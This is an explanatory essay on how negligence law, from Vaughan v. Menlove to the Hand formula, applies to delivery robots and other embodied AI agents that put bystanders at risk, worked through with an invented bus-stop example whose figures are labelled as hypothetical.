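# The standard of care that robots and other embodied AI agents owe bystanders

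## What negligence law asks of a robot near people

The standard of care is the amount of care a person must take to avoid harming others. It is the central test in negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. English and American judges developed it in disputes about haystacks, water pipes and, later, motor cars. It now has to cover embodied AI agents, which are AI systems that sense their surroundings and act on them through a body, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and humanoids. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) points out that these machines, unlike chatbots, can hit, cut or bump somebody, whether or not anyone meant them to.

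A robot cannot move without creating some risk, so those who build it, permit it on a city's streets or judge it after an accident must decide how much risk it may impose on people who never agreed to bear any. Stopping can also create risk. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis encountered dark traffic signals. *Make Room for Robots*, by Moe and Andrews, describes how the cars treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, as the traffic rules require, and sent requests for remote staff to confirm that they could go on. The staff could not keep up with the requests, and the cars stopped where they were, blocking junctions and hindering emergency crews. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages and had to retrieve 64 cars by hand. The hazard arose because so many cars behaved cautiously at the same time.

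### Duty, breach, causation and damage

A claimant in negligence must establish four elements, which are the same in England and almost every US state. First, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take care towards that person or a class that includes them. Second, the defendant must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care. Third, the breach must have caused the harm. The Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that a claimant in English law must prove on the balance of probabilities that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and also that it was a reasonably foreseeable result. Fourth, the claimant must have suffered damage. Moe and Andrews quote a Chicago pedestrian who met a delivery robot with its headlights on and "instinctively got out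 of its way". Even if the robot was driving badly, a pedestrian who steps aside unhurt will usually have no claim.

Courts use the standard of care to decide whether a defendant breached a duty, and the standard is objective. A court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of how clever or well-meaning the defendant actually was. The classic authority is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said that "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack burst into flames, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's two cottages.

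Menlove's lawyer argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, and should not suffer for lacking the highest order of intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal replied that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. By the same reasoning, a company cannot excuse a collision by showing that its robot did the best its sensors and software allowed. Menlove was also insured, and one of the judges thought this explained why he was so ready to take the chance. A company that sends a robot along a crowded pavement is in a comparable position, because most of what an accident could destroy belongs to other people.

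Reasonable care also has a limit. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co* (1856), a water company had fitted a street main with a fire-plug of the best design then known. The plug worked well for 25 years, until water escaped from it during one of the severest frosts on record and flooded a house. The jury found for the householder, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the verdict. Baron Alderson, one of the judges, defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not. The company had met this standard, even though its precautions failed, because it had guarded against the frosts that experience would lead prudent people to expect.

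The best-known modern wording of the US negligence standard is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow. Under the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, a person who "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances" is negligent. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions that would reduce the risk. The Hand formula expresses these factors as an inequality.

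This law developed around human conduct, and lawyers have had to ask whether it applies to machines that choose their own movements. Lavy, Munden and colleagues addressed the question in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology. The statement finds "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures, according to the Law Gazette, but adds that this does not appear to have happened yet. It does not bind courts, but Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported it, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

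### Product liability and strict liability

Negligence is one of several routes to compensation. Another is product liability, which makes those who make and sell a defective product liable for the harm it causes. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the injured person must prove the defect but not that the producer acted unreasonably, as Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains. The claim therefore depends on the condition of the robot and not, as in negligence, on the conduct of the people responsible for it.

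Strict liability does not depend on any lack of care, so a defendant who took every reasonable precaution still has to pay. Baron Martin rejected that result in the Birmingham case because it would "make the company responsible as insurers".

A claimant can plead more than one of these. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that a parking attendant at Arizona State University sued Starship Technologies, which makes delivery robots. She alleges that one of its robots backed into her and knocked her down, and she claims in both negligence and strict product liability. To win in negligence, she has to show that Starship was careless, while the product claim depends on whether the robot was defective.

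### Why the robot cannot be the defendant

*AI and the Law* states that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them, and a claimant must find a person or company to hold responsible. The candidates may include the developer of the underlying model, the supplier of its training data, the firm that built the model into a product, the seller, and whoever was using it. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer answers for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong. Whittaker notes that nobody can be vicariously liable for the failures of an AI system, because it is not a person who could commit the wrong.

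Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This view comes from a discussion of causation and should not be read as removing the need to prove breach. The Taskforce accepts that the victim bears the loss where no one was at fault and no strict liability regime applies.

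"The robot's standard of care" is therefore shorthand that can refer to two different tests. Under one, a court judges the makers and operators by how they designed and tested the machine, what speed they chose for it and how they supervised it. Under the other, the court judges the robot's movements as if a person had made them in the same place.

The outcome of a negligence case can depend on whether the court judges the companies' conduct or the robot's behaviour. *AI and the Law* imagines a domestic robot whose makers followed every applicable standard and designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. It harmed no one in an enormous number of tests. Then, while cleaning a home, it injures an infant, and nobody can find out why, though it may have mistaken the child for rubbish. The Commission thinks that harm of this general kind is foreseeable, even if very unlikely, but that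 companies which took all reasonable precautions may still not be in breach. Yet if a human cleaner had done the same thing, almost any court would readily call it careless, so the infant might win if the court judged the robot's behaviour instead. Since only people and companies can be defendants, ordinary negligence starts from their conduct, and anyone who wants to judge the robot's behaviour directly has to explain why a company should answer for it.

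Making robots legal persons would not settle what standard of care they owe bystanders. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports the Commission's view that it is not clear any current system is advanced enough for legal personality. Even if one were, a court would still need a standard to judge it by, and Legal Futures quotes the Commission as doubting that a reasonable human professional is the right comparison for a system whose skills may be superior.

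### Bystanders, and the robots they now meet

A bystander is a person exposed to the machine's risk who does not own, operate, ride in or work with it. A buyer can read the warnings, compare prices or decide against the robot, a passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen to get in, and warehouse staff who share a floor with robots can expect some training. A pedestrian has had no such choice or preparation. Moe and Andrews stress this lack of consent, noting that the machines weigh from 40 to 4,000 pounds (about 18 to 1,800 kg) and have to respond to the behaviour of strangers. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes a similar point about control by contrasting a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their care; the bystander's position is much closer to the patient's.

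A pedestrian also has no contract with the businesses behind the robot. This matters because businesses that develop and use AI divide losses among themselves mainly by contract, as Whittaker reports. Pedestrians usually get nothing from the delivery either, though there are exceptions. Fortune (2026) reports that Coco Robotics, a delivery-robot company in Los Angeles, has begun to send its robots' data on pavement obstacles to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Some bystanders are children, who may run towards a robot out of curiosity and cannot be expected to understand a warning light or guess which way the robot will turn.

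These encounters are already routine in some cities. Coco was running roughly 1,000 robots in the United States and Europe in April 2026, and Serve Robotics had deployed 2,000 in the United States by December 2025, according to The Robot Report. In Chicago, where both companies operate, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the robots by mid-April 2026. Moe and Andrews say that over a quarter of them filed incident reports, including reports of collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs and pushchairs. Petition signers are not a random sample, so the reports are better evidence of the kinds of incident that can happen than of their frequency. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes.

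Robots in homes are at an earlier stage. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) reports that Figure AI placed its Figure 03 humanoid in homes for testing in late 2025, a few months after Unitree started shipping its R1 humanoid for $4,900. A visitor to a home with such a robot is as much a bystander as a pedestrian is.

### A delivery robot at a bus stop

An invented case makes the choices easier to compare. None of its figures comes from a real robot.

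A delivery robot weighing 50 kg travels along a pavement at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its route takes it within 1 m of people waiting at a bus stop, and some of them are children. The robot can do one of the following:

- keep its speed;
- slow to 0.5 m/s for 10 m, and then speed up again;
- wait until the people leave.

Slowing from 1.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s reduces the danger more than proportionally, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. The robot's speed falls to a third, but its energy falls to a ninth, from about 56 joules to about 6. Slowing down also leaves more time to react. If a child steps out 1 m ahead and the robot does not brake, it reaches the child in two seconds instead of two thirds of a second. The lower speed adds about 13 seconds to each 10 m pass, which takes 20 seconds instead of just under 7.

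Operators can also slow their robots near bus stops in practice. In Chicago, a Serve robot and a Coco robot smashed the glass panels of two bus shelters in separate crashes, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Serve said that its crash injured no one. It then changed its software to slow its robots around shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

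Waiting may be the safest choice for the people at the stop, but nobody can predict how long it will take. The bus may be ten minutes away, more passengers may arrive, and at a busy stop the pavement may not clear all afternoon. A stationary robot also takes up room, and on a narrow pavement it could force a wheelchair user into the road.

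## Who owes the bystander care, and against which harms

Suppose the robot keeps its speed and hits a child who steps out from the bus stop. Before a court considers whether the robot should have slowed down, the child's lawyers must identify a person or company that owed the child a duty of care. The child has no contract to rely on. In the nineteenth century, a pedestrian could sue a careless coach driver, but a claim against the coach's maker usually failed because the pedestrian had no contract with the maker.

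### From the buyer to the stranger

Courts once used privity of contract, the rule that a contract gives rights only to the people who made it, to confine a maker's duty of care to the immediate buyer. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a history of how New York's courts gave up the rule, starts from *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an 1842 English case that American judges adopted. A mail coach with hidden defects broke down, and the court held that the man who had contracted to supply it was not liable to someone injured on it.

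In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Cardozo of New York's highest court removed this barrier for dangerous products. Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who resold it to Donald MacPherson. MacPherson fell out of the car when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer. Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that a manufacturer must take care, whatever its contracts provide, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

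The House of Lords took a similar step for Britain in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). A woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that held a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. Lord Macmillan drew on *MacPherson* and remarked that American law had "advanced considerably" on the point. Lord Atkin stated the wider principle that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone their conduct affects so closely and directly that they ought to have that person in mind. Cardozo's 1916 test covered people who use a product, while Lord Atkin's principle also covers a pedestrian who has never touched the robot passing a metre away.

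In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that a bystander could rely on strict product liability against both the manufacturer and the retailer. Sandra Elmore's Rambler had covered only 2,751 miles when a witness saw sparks underneath it. The car then swerved across the road and hit Anna Waters's car. A jury could find from the evidence that the drive shaft had come loose because of a defect present when the dealer sold the car. Justice Peters wrote for a unanimous court that bystanders were, if anything, "entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user", provided that injury to them was reasonably foreseeable. Buyers can look for defects and choose a reputable make and dealer, but bystanders ordinarily can do neither.

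*Elmore* does not raise the standard of care in negligence, because the claimants did not have to prove carelessness. Its reasoning still matters when a negligence court decides whose safety a company must consider. The argument that buyers can inspect a product better than bystanders can is weaker for robots than for cars, since a household that buys a humanoid cannot inspect its software any better than a visitor can. But the argument that only the buyer chose the product is just as strong for robots.

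### Several companies behind one robot

Once the duty of care no longer depends on a contract, several parties may owe it to the same child. The table's examples are invented.

| Party | What it controls | Carelessness that could injure the child |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, design and testing of the AI model, warnings about its weaknesses | Training the model on too few images of small children |
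| Hardware maker | Sensors, motors, brakes, weight and shape | Supplying brakes that fade in the rain |
| Integrator | How the model and hardware work together, top speed, emergency stops, tests of the whole robot | Leaving a blind spot below the front camera |
| Operator | Routes, hours, maintenance, response to incidents | Sending robots past a school stop at home time |
| Remote supervisor | The robot's movements when it asks for help | Telling it to proceed without checking the video |
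| Owner | Which robot to buy, where to allow it, whether to have it repaired | Keeping it in service after a safety recall |

A delivery company that designs, owns and runs its own robots fills most of these roles, which makes the claimant's task easier. If different businesses fill them, each is liable for its own carelessness, and the child may sue more than one. The remote supervisor is usually an employee, so the employer will normally be vicariously liable for a careless instruction.

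Herbosch writes that developers, as makers of software, already have a duty to make it reliable and to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. In his account, a business that deploys an AI agent must choose one suited to the task and supervise it diligently, and he would expect more care from the business the more it knows about the agent's limitations. On that view, a developer that warns an operator about poor performance in low sun has partly met its own duty and increased the care the operator owes.

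*MacPherson* also bears on the relation between a robot's integrator and its suppliers. Buick had bought the faulty wheel from the reputable Imperial Wheel Company, but Cardozo held that Buick was still responsible for the finished car and had to put its parts through "ordinary and simple tests". He left open whether the wheel's manufacturer owed MacPherson a duty of care, because its mistake could hurt him only if Buick also failed to inspect the wheel. Courts later extended the duty to makers of components, but a model developer may still argue that it relied on the integrator to find faults.

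That argument is weaker for an AI model than it was for a wheel. A reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood, but no simple test reveals every image that a neural network (a model that learns its own rules from examples) will misread. An integrator that tested thoroughly therefore has a better excuse than Buick had, and the developer has less reason than a wheel maker to expect somebody else to catch its mistakes.

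### Foreseeability at three stages

Owing the child a duty does not oblige a company to guard against everything that might happen. The main limit is foreseeability, and US courts apply it more than once in the same case. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, traces it through three stages:

- **Duty.** A judge decides whether the defendant should have anticipated harm to the claimant, or to people in the claimant's position.
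- **Breach.** A jury considers how likely and how serious the harm would have looked beforehand, and what precautions were available.
- **Proximate cause.** A jury decides whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. English lawyers call this question remoteness.

The stage at which a court considers foreseeability can determine whether a jury hears the claim, because a judge who finds no duty can dismiss it without a trial. Abungu reports that Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, while most states still use it there. If Arizona law governs the parking attendant's suit against Starship, the company cannot avoid a duty by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the accident, though it can still make that argument about breach and proximate cause.

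The classic decision on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), also written by Cardozo. A man carrying a parcel jumped aboard a moving train. One guard reached out to help him, another pushed him from behind, and the parcel fell onto the rails. It was wrapped in newspaper and contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf.

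Cardozo held that the railway had not been negligent towards the injured woman. The guards might have been careless with the passenger's property, but nothing about the parcel warned them that dropping it could hurt someone standing many feet away. Judge Andrews, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to endanger others unreasonably. He would have limited liability at the later stage of proximate cause, and he admitted that drawing the line there was "practical politics" and not logic.

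The Palsgraf decision depended more on what the guards could have known about the package than on how far away Palsgraf stood. When her lawyers asked for a second hearing, the New York Court of Appeals (1928) replied that even if she had stood nearer, nobody would have foreseen injury from a falling package "not known to contain explosives".

The Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from much of the Commonwealth, considered remoteness in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*. According to StudyBuddy Pro's summary, a ship spilled oil into a harbour while refuelling and left without cleaning it up. The oil drifted to a wharf. Two days later, hot metal from work on the wharf landed on a floating rag and ignited the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf.

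The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also congealed on the wharf's slipways, a minor nuisance but a direct result of the spill. Under *In re Polemis*, an English decision of 1921, a careless defendant had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. In that case a falling board had struck a spark in a ship's hold, which ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. Viscount Simonds, giving the Privy Council's judgment, refused to follow *Polemis*. Liability now depended on whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen" (quoted in Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' note on the case), so the wharf's owners lost their claim for the fire.

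The test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, regardless of its extent. If a reasonable operator would have foreseen that its robot might break a child's leg, the company must pay for the whole injury, even if the child's unusually brittle bones made it worse.

### How to describe the harm

*The Wagon Mound* could have gone the other way if the judges had described the damage more generally. "Damage to a wharf from spilled oil" covers both the fouled slipways, which were foreseeable, and the fire, which was not. Lawyers in a robot case will also dispute how generally to describe the harm. The child's lawyer will say that a delivery robot struck a child at a bus stop, while the company's lawyer will say that low winter sun threw the reflection of a passing van onto wet shelter glass and that this particular network mistook the child for part of the reflection.

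An accident may be truthfully described either as a robot striking a child or as a robot striking a child after misreading a reflection. The second description will look less foreseeable, because adding a detail can never make an event more probable. A defendant can therefore make any accident look freakish by adding details, since no accident happens exactly as anyone imagined it. A claimant can mislead in the opposite direction by describing the harm as "somebody is hurt", which makes almost any injury foreseeable.

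A sensible way to choose between descriptions of the harm is to look at the precaution the claimant says the company should have taken. Slowing down near a bus stop protects children whether the robot misses them because of a reflection, a dirty lens or a late sensor signal. A reasonable operator would see why the robot should slow down without predicting the reflection, so the description should leave the reflection out. In *The Wagon Mound*, the description should include the oil's flammability, because someone who knew of it would have had a much stronger reason to stop work on the wharf or clear the oil away.

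UK courts have favoured the general description in several cases about injured children, including two that Abungu cites. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. One fell in while a boy was playing there, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotting boat on its land, and it fell on a fourteen-year-old who was trying to repair it, leaving him paralysed. The House of Lords held the council liable because it should have expected children to meddle with the boat and hurt themselves in some way. A company that runs robots past a bus stop in England should expect a court to take a similar view of a misread reflection.

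### Whether opacity should excuse the developer

The developer of an AI model can also argue that if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, it is hard to expect a reasonable person to foresee it. Abungu takes this argument from the lawyer Yavar Bathaee. Huberman, writing about tort theory, raises a related worry that machine learning may cause harm that nobody can trace to a wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user.

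Abungu responds that developers chose the opacity. Engineers build complex systems by abstraction, specifying only a component's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Developers of deep learning models specify a goal and let training find whatever internal rules achieve it. They could use simpler models whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees, but these are usually less accurate. They also choose autonomy when they reward a system for good results instead of writing out every decision. Abungu concludes that a company should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it accepted in exchange for performance.

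Abungu's argument is weak where it supposes that a readable model could replace an opaque one. No decision tree simple enough for a person to read could recognise children in camera images nearly as well as a neural network does, and a robot that used one would probably hit more children. Choosing an opaque model may therefore be the careful choice, but Abungu's conclusion does not depend on that choice being wrong. A developer that knowingly uses a component it cannot fully predict can foresee that the component will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and can plan for that with lower speeds, separate collision sensors or human supervision.

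Abungu would change the law mainly at the duty stage. Where an autonomous agent causes personal injury through misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction, courts would treat the injury as foreseeable to the agent's developer. The claimant would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular error. States such as Oregon, which effectively presume a duty, need no change. States such as Iowa and Nebraska, where policy reasons can displace the presumption, should accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. The biggest change would come in states such as New York, where judges examine the facts of each case before recognising a duty. Juries would still examine the facts when they decide breach and proximate cause.

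This reform would change little for the operator of a pavement robot, because any court can see that a 50 kg machine moving among pedestrians may hit one. It would matter more to a developer that supplied a general-purpose model to a robot builder without knowing which streets the robot would use. The proposal also leaves out purely financial loss, so it would not help a café that lost customers because a broken-down robot blocked its door.

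Herbosch sees less need for reform. He argues that negligence has only ever required a foreseeable category of harm, and that developers and deployers can easily foresee that an AI system will make mistakes and roughly what harm will follow, such as a collision. He concludes that existing law needs targeted refinements rather than a new framework. But his argument partly assumes that current systems perform specific tasks with readily identifiable dangers. This assumption fits a delivery robot well but a humanoid less well, because a machine that cooks, lifts and tidies can hurt a visitor in many more ways. Herbosch accepts that the position may change as agents become more autonomous and less predictable.

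Abungu reports that Weil wants courts to widen foreseeability at proximate cause, holding developers liable when they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. Weil's main concern is catastrophe, but the point about foreseeability applies equally to a single broken leg. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that compensation would be impossible after the worst disasters and proposes punitive damages to make developers take account of them earlier.

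The two reforms would help different claimants. Abungu's would save a claim that a judge might dismiss before trial. The company could still tell the jury about the reflection, because on Abungu's account of US law, a claim can fail at proximate cause if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Abungu thinks juries already treat both sides fairly on that question. A claimant who doubts this would also want Weil's rule.

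### Whether foreseeability would still exclude anything

A critic can object that these broad categories make foreseeability an empty test. If every injury from a malfunction is foreseeable, it is hard to think of a robot injury that would fail the test. Abungu discusses a version of this objection by Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that a duty to prevent harm whether or not it is foreseeable asks too much of people. They add that it would not make anyone safer, because nobody can take precautions against what they cannot foresee.

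Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at breach and proximate cause, and that broader duties might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. The first reply is stronger. The foreseeability test would exclude very little at the duty stage, but this is already true for motorists, since no judge needs evidence that a driver should foresee pedestrians. A foreseeable injury also does not guarantee compensation. For instance, the companies behind the Law Commission's imagined domestic robot might escape liability for the infant's injury even though that kind of harm was foreseeable. If courts also described the harm broadly at proximate cause, claimants would still have to prove breach. Defendants would be treated almost as fairly, provided that juries judged breach by what the company knew or should have known at the time, not by what the accident revealed.

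### What one accident tells the operator of a fleet

What a company should have known depends on what has already happened to its machines. Simonds discusses *Sharp v. Powell* (1872), in which a man's servant washed a van in the street on a freezing day. The water would normally have run into a drain, but ice had blocked the grating, so the water spread over the road and froze, and a horse slipped and broke its leg. The employer was not liable because there was no evidence that he knew the grating was blocked. Chief Justice Bovill said the result could be different where a person knows, or has reasonable means of knowing, that something unusual is likely to cause harm.

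A robot operator is unusually well placed to foresee accidents. Its robots record what their sensors detect and how they respond. Herbosch argues that careful developers must keep accurate logs of an agent's performance, especially if it continues to learn or receives updates. If one robot fails to detect a child because of a reflection, the log may show why. Every other robot with the same software and sensors is likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions, so the operator can no longer call the next such accident unforeseeable, even if it involves a different robot in another city.

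One human driver's lapse reveals little about the next driver, and a defect in one of Buick's wheels revealed little about the others. The dissenting judge in *MacPherson* emphasised that Imperial had already supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of which had proved to be made of defective wood. The majority still required Buick to inspect, so a clean record does not excuse a manufacturer from ordinary testing. A bad record is more damaging for a robot company than it would have been for Buick, because each wheel was a separate piece of wood, whereas a whole fleet of robots may run identical software.

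A large fleet also makes rare events predictable. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fault appears once in every million passes of a bus stop, and that each robot makes 20 passes a day. A single robot would encounter the fault about once in 137 years. A fleet of 2,000 would make 40,000 passes a day and encounter it about every 25 days. An operator should therefore judge foreseeability across the whole fleet and its full time in service.

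A crash puts operators on notice only about robots that share its cause. A seized wheel bearing may point to poor maintenance of one machine, while a perception error in shared software affects every robot that runs it. After the bus shelter crashes in Chicago, Serve and Coco could each expect their other robots to have trouble with shelters. A third operator that read about both crashes could hardly claim complete surprise if its own robot hit a shelter, though it might use different sensors and software.

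An operator also needs time to find the cause and correct it. How long it may reasonably take depends on what it can do in the meantime. If it can send a lower speed limit to every robot within minutes, it will struggle to defend letting them run at full speed for a week while engineers study the logs.

### The child at the bus stop

The child who darts out in front of the robot should easily establish that the operator owed a duty of care, because it chose the route and the speed, and that the integrator did too, because it decided how the robot would react. Unlike the plaintiff in Palsgraf, the child was where anyone would expect a moving robot to be dangerous. Whether the model developer owed a duty depends more on the state. In New York, the developer could argue that it did not know its model would guide a robot past children, but Abungu's reform would remove that argument.

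Foreseeability also favours the child when a court considers breach. Children at bus stops play, chase each other and step out without looking, and the robot's code may even include an assumption about how fast a child can run. If a shelter hid the child until the last moment, the operator should still have known that shelters hide children. To decide whether the robot should have slowed down, a court must weigh the risk against the burden of avoiding it, and some collisions happen despite reasonable care.

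If the child proves breach, the result at proximate cause depends on how the injury came about:

- **The robot misreads a reflection and breaks the child's leg.** The cause is unusual but the harm is exactly what slowing down would have guarded against. An English court would probably allow the claim. In the United States the company could try to persuade a jury that the chain of events was too unexpected.
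- **The child jumps back to avoid the robot and falls in front of a bus.** The robot never touches the child, but people do step out of the way of robots, and at a bus stop there is traffic beside them. Serious injury from a bus is a foreseeable result of frightening a child at the kerb.
- **The robot hits the child, topples over and explodes, because a customer has hidden fireworks in its locker.** Flying glass injures a woman in a flat across the street. The operator may have been careless towards the child, but on Cardozo's reasoning it was not careless towards her, because nothing warned it about the fireworks. Andrews would have let a jury consider her claim. If the operator had known what was in the locker, she would have a much stronger case under either approach.

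## Weighing the risk against the cost of avoiding it

An operator that could foresee its robot hitting a child breached its duty only if it should have acted differently. To decide whether it should have, American lawyers often use the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1947 case about a sunken barge.

### A barge with nobody aboard

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a 1947 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. Two men from a tug carelessly adjusted its lines while preparing to move a barge nearby, and all six broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the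 leak, and it sank. The bargee, the man responsible for looking after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

The men from the tug were at fault for setting the barges adrift. The court also had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners company, was at fault for the bargee's absence. If so, it would recover less for the sinking. Hand reviewed a century of decisions and found no general rule. He said the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. A storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but the burden matters too, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Because it was wartime, the January days were short and barges were constantly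 moving in and out, the court held that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, so Conners bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand considered one precaution, keeping a bargee aboard by day. He left open whether anyone had to stay aboard at night, and he did not ask whether shipping flour by barge was worth its dangers. A court that follows him compares the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a precaution lowers the probability of injury from P₀ to P₁, the company must take it when B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

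### The sum at the bus stop

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the delivery robot at the bus stop injures someone once in every 200,000 passes at full speed, and that the average injury causes a loss of $40,000. The expected loss is then $0.20 a pass. Slowing to 0.5 m/s cuts the risk to one injury in 1,000,000 passes and the expected loss to $0.04 a pass. The robot's time is worth $12 an hour.

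| Choice | Expected loss per pass | Extra cost, compared with the row above | Expected loss avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full speed | $0.20 | – | – |
| Slow down for 10 m | $0.04 | $0.044 (13.3 seconds) | $0.16 |
| Wait three minutes for the stop to clear, then pass slowly | $0 | $0.60 (180 seconds) | $0.04 |

Under the Hand formula, the operator must make the robot slow down, because slowing down costs 4.4 cents in delay and avoids 16 cents of expected loss. The operator does not have to make the robot wait, because waiting would cost 60 cents to avoid the remaining 4 cents of expected loss.

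The value of an activity as a whole does not excuse a company for passing up a cheap way to prevent four injuries in five. Suppose each pass is worth $1 to the company and its customers, which is five times the expected loss even at full speed. Running robots past the stop may then be worthwhile, but a company that considered only this comparison could wrongly conclude that it need not take the precaution.

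Assessing precautions together can also mislead, because the combination can look worthwhile even when one of them costs more than it avoids. If 30 seconds were enough for the stop to clear, the wait would cost $0.10. Slowing and waiting together would cost $0.144 and avoid $0.20. But slowing alone would avoid $0.16, so adding the wait would cost $0.10 to avoid another $0.04.

The example understates the case for slowing because it keeps the average loss at $40,000 for both speeds, although a slower robot hits less hard. It also treats a waiting robot as harmless, although the robot may be in people's way. And it averages over every hour of the day, whereas Hand stressed that danger varies with place and time. An operator whose robots slowed only when people were at the stop would get most of the safety benefit with less delay.

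### Ten million passes a year

A fleet of about 1,400 robots, each passing a bus stop 20 times a day, makes roughly 10 million passes a year. The fleet injures 50 people a year at full speed, for a loss of $2 million, and 10 at the lower speed, for a loss of $400,000. Slowing takes about 37,000 hours of robot time, worth $444,000, and prevents 40 injuries, at a cost of about $11,100 each. Waiting would prevent the remaining 10 injuries for another $6 million, or $600,000 each.

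Thirteen seconds and a one-in-200,000 chance both sound trivial. Multiplying everything by 10 million leaves the ratios unchanged but makes the choice easier to see, because 40 injured people do not sound trivial.

The result depends on the inputs. Changing one at a time gives the points at which the formula would no longer require the robot to slow down:

| Input | Figure in the example | Slowing fails the test if the figure is |
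|---|---|---|
| Value of the robot's time | $12 an hour | above $43.20 an hour |
| Average loss per injury | $40,000 | below about $11,100 |
| Risk at full speed | 1 in 200,000 | below about 1 in 720,000 |
| Share of injuries that slowing prevents | 80% | below about 22% |

The three-minute wait would pass the test only if the average injury cost more than $600,000. A shorter wait would pass if it cleared the stop in less than 12 seconds.

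The risk at full speed is probably the hardest input for a new operator to estimate. The operator would need about 2.2 million passes without an injury to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 720,000, so a million would not be enough. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, tells companies to vary their assumptions, particularly if they are using the figures to argue against a further precaution.

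Hand himself did not expect anyone to do such sums. Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, quotes a 1949 opinion in which Hand called attempts to quantify the factors "illusory", partly because statistics on probability were never available. Robot operators can now collect those statistics from their logs. But Hand had raised a deeper objection in a 1940 opinion. He said that deciding how much care is due involves a choice between "incommensurables", and that this is why the law leaves it to a jury. That objection still applies to robots, because operators cannot use their logs to establish that a child's broken leg is worth $40,000.

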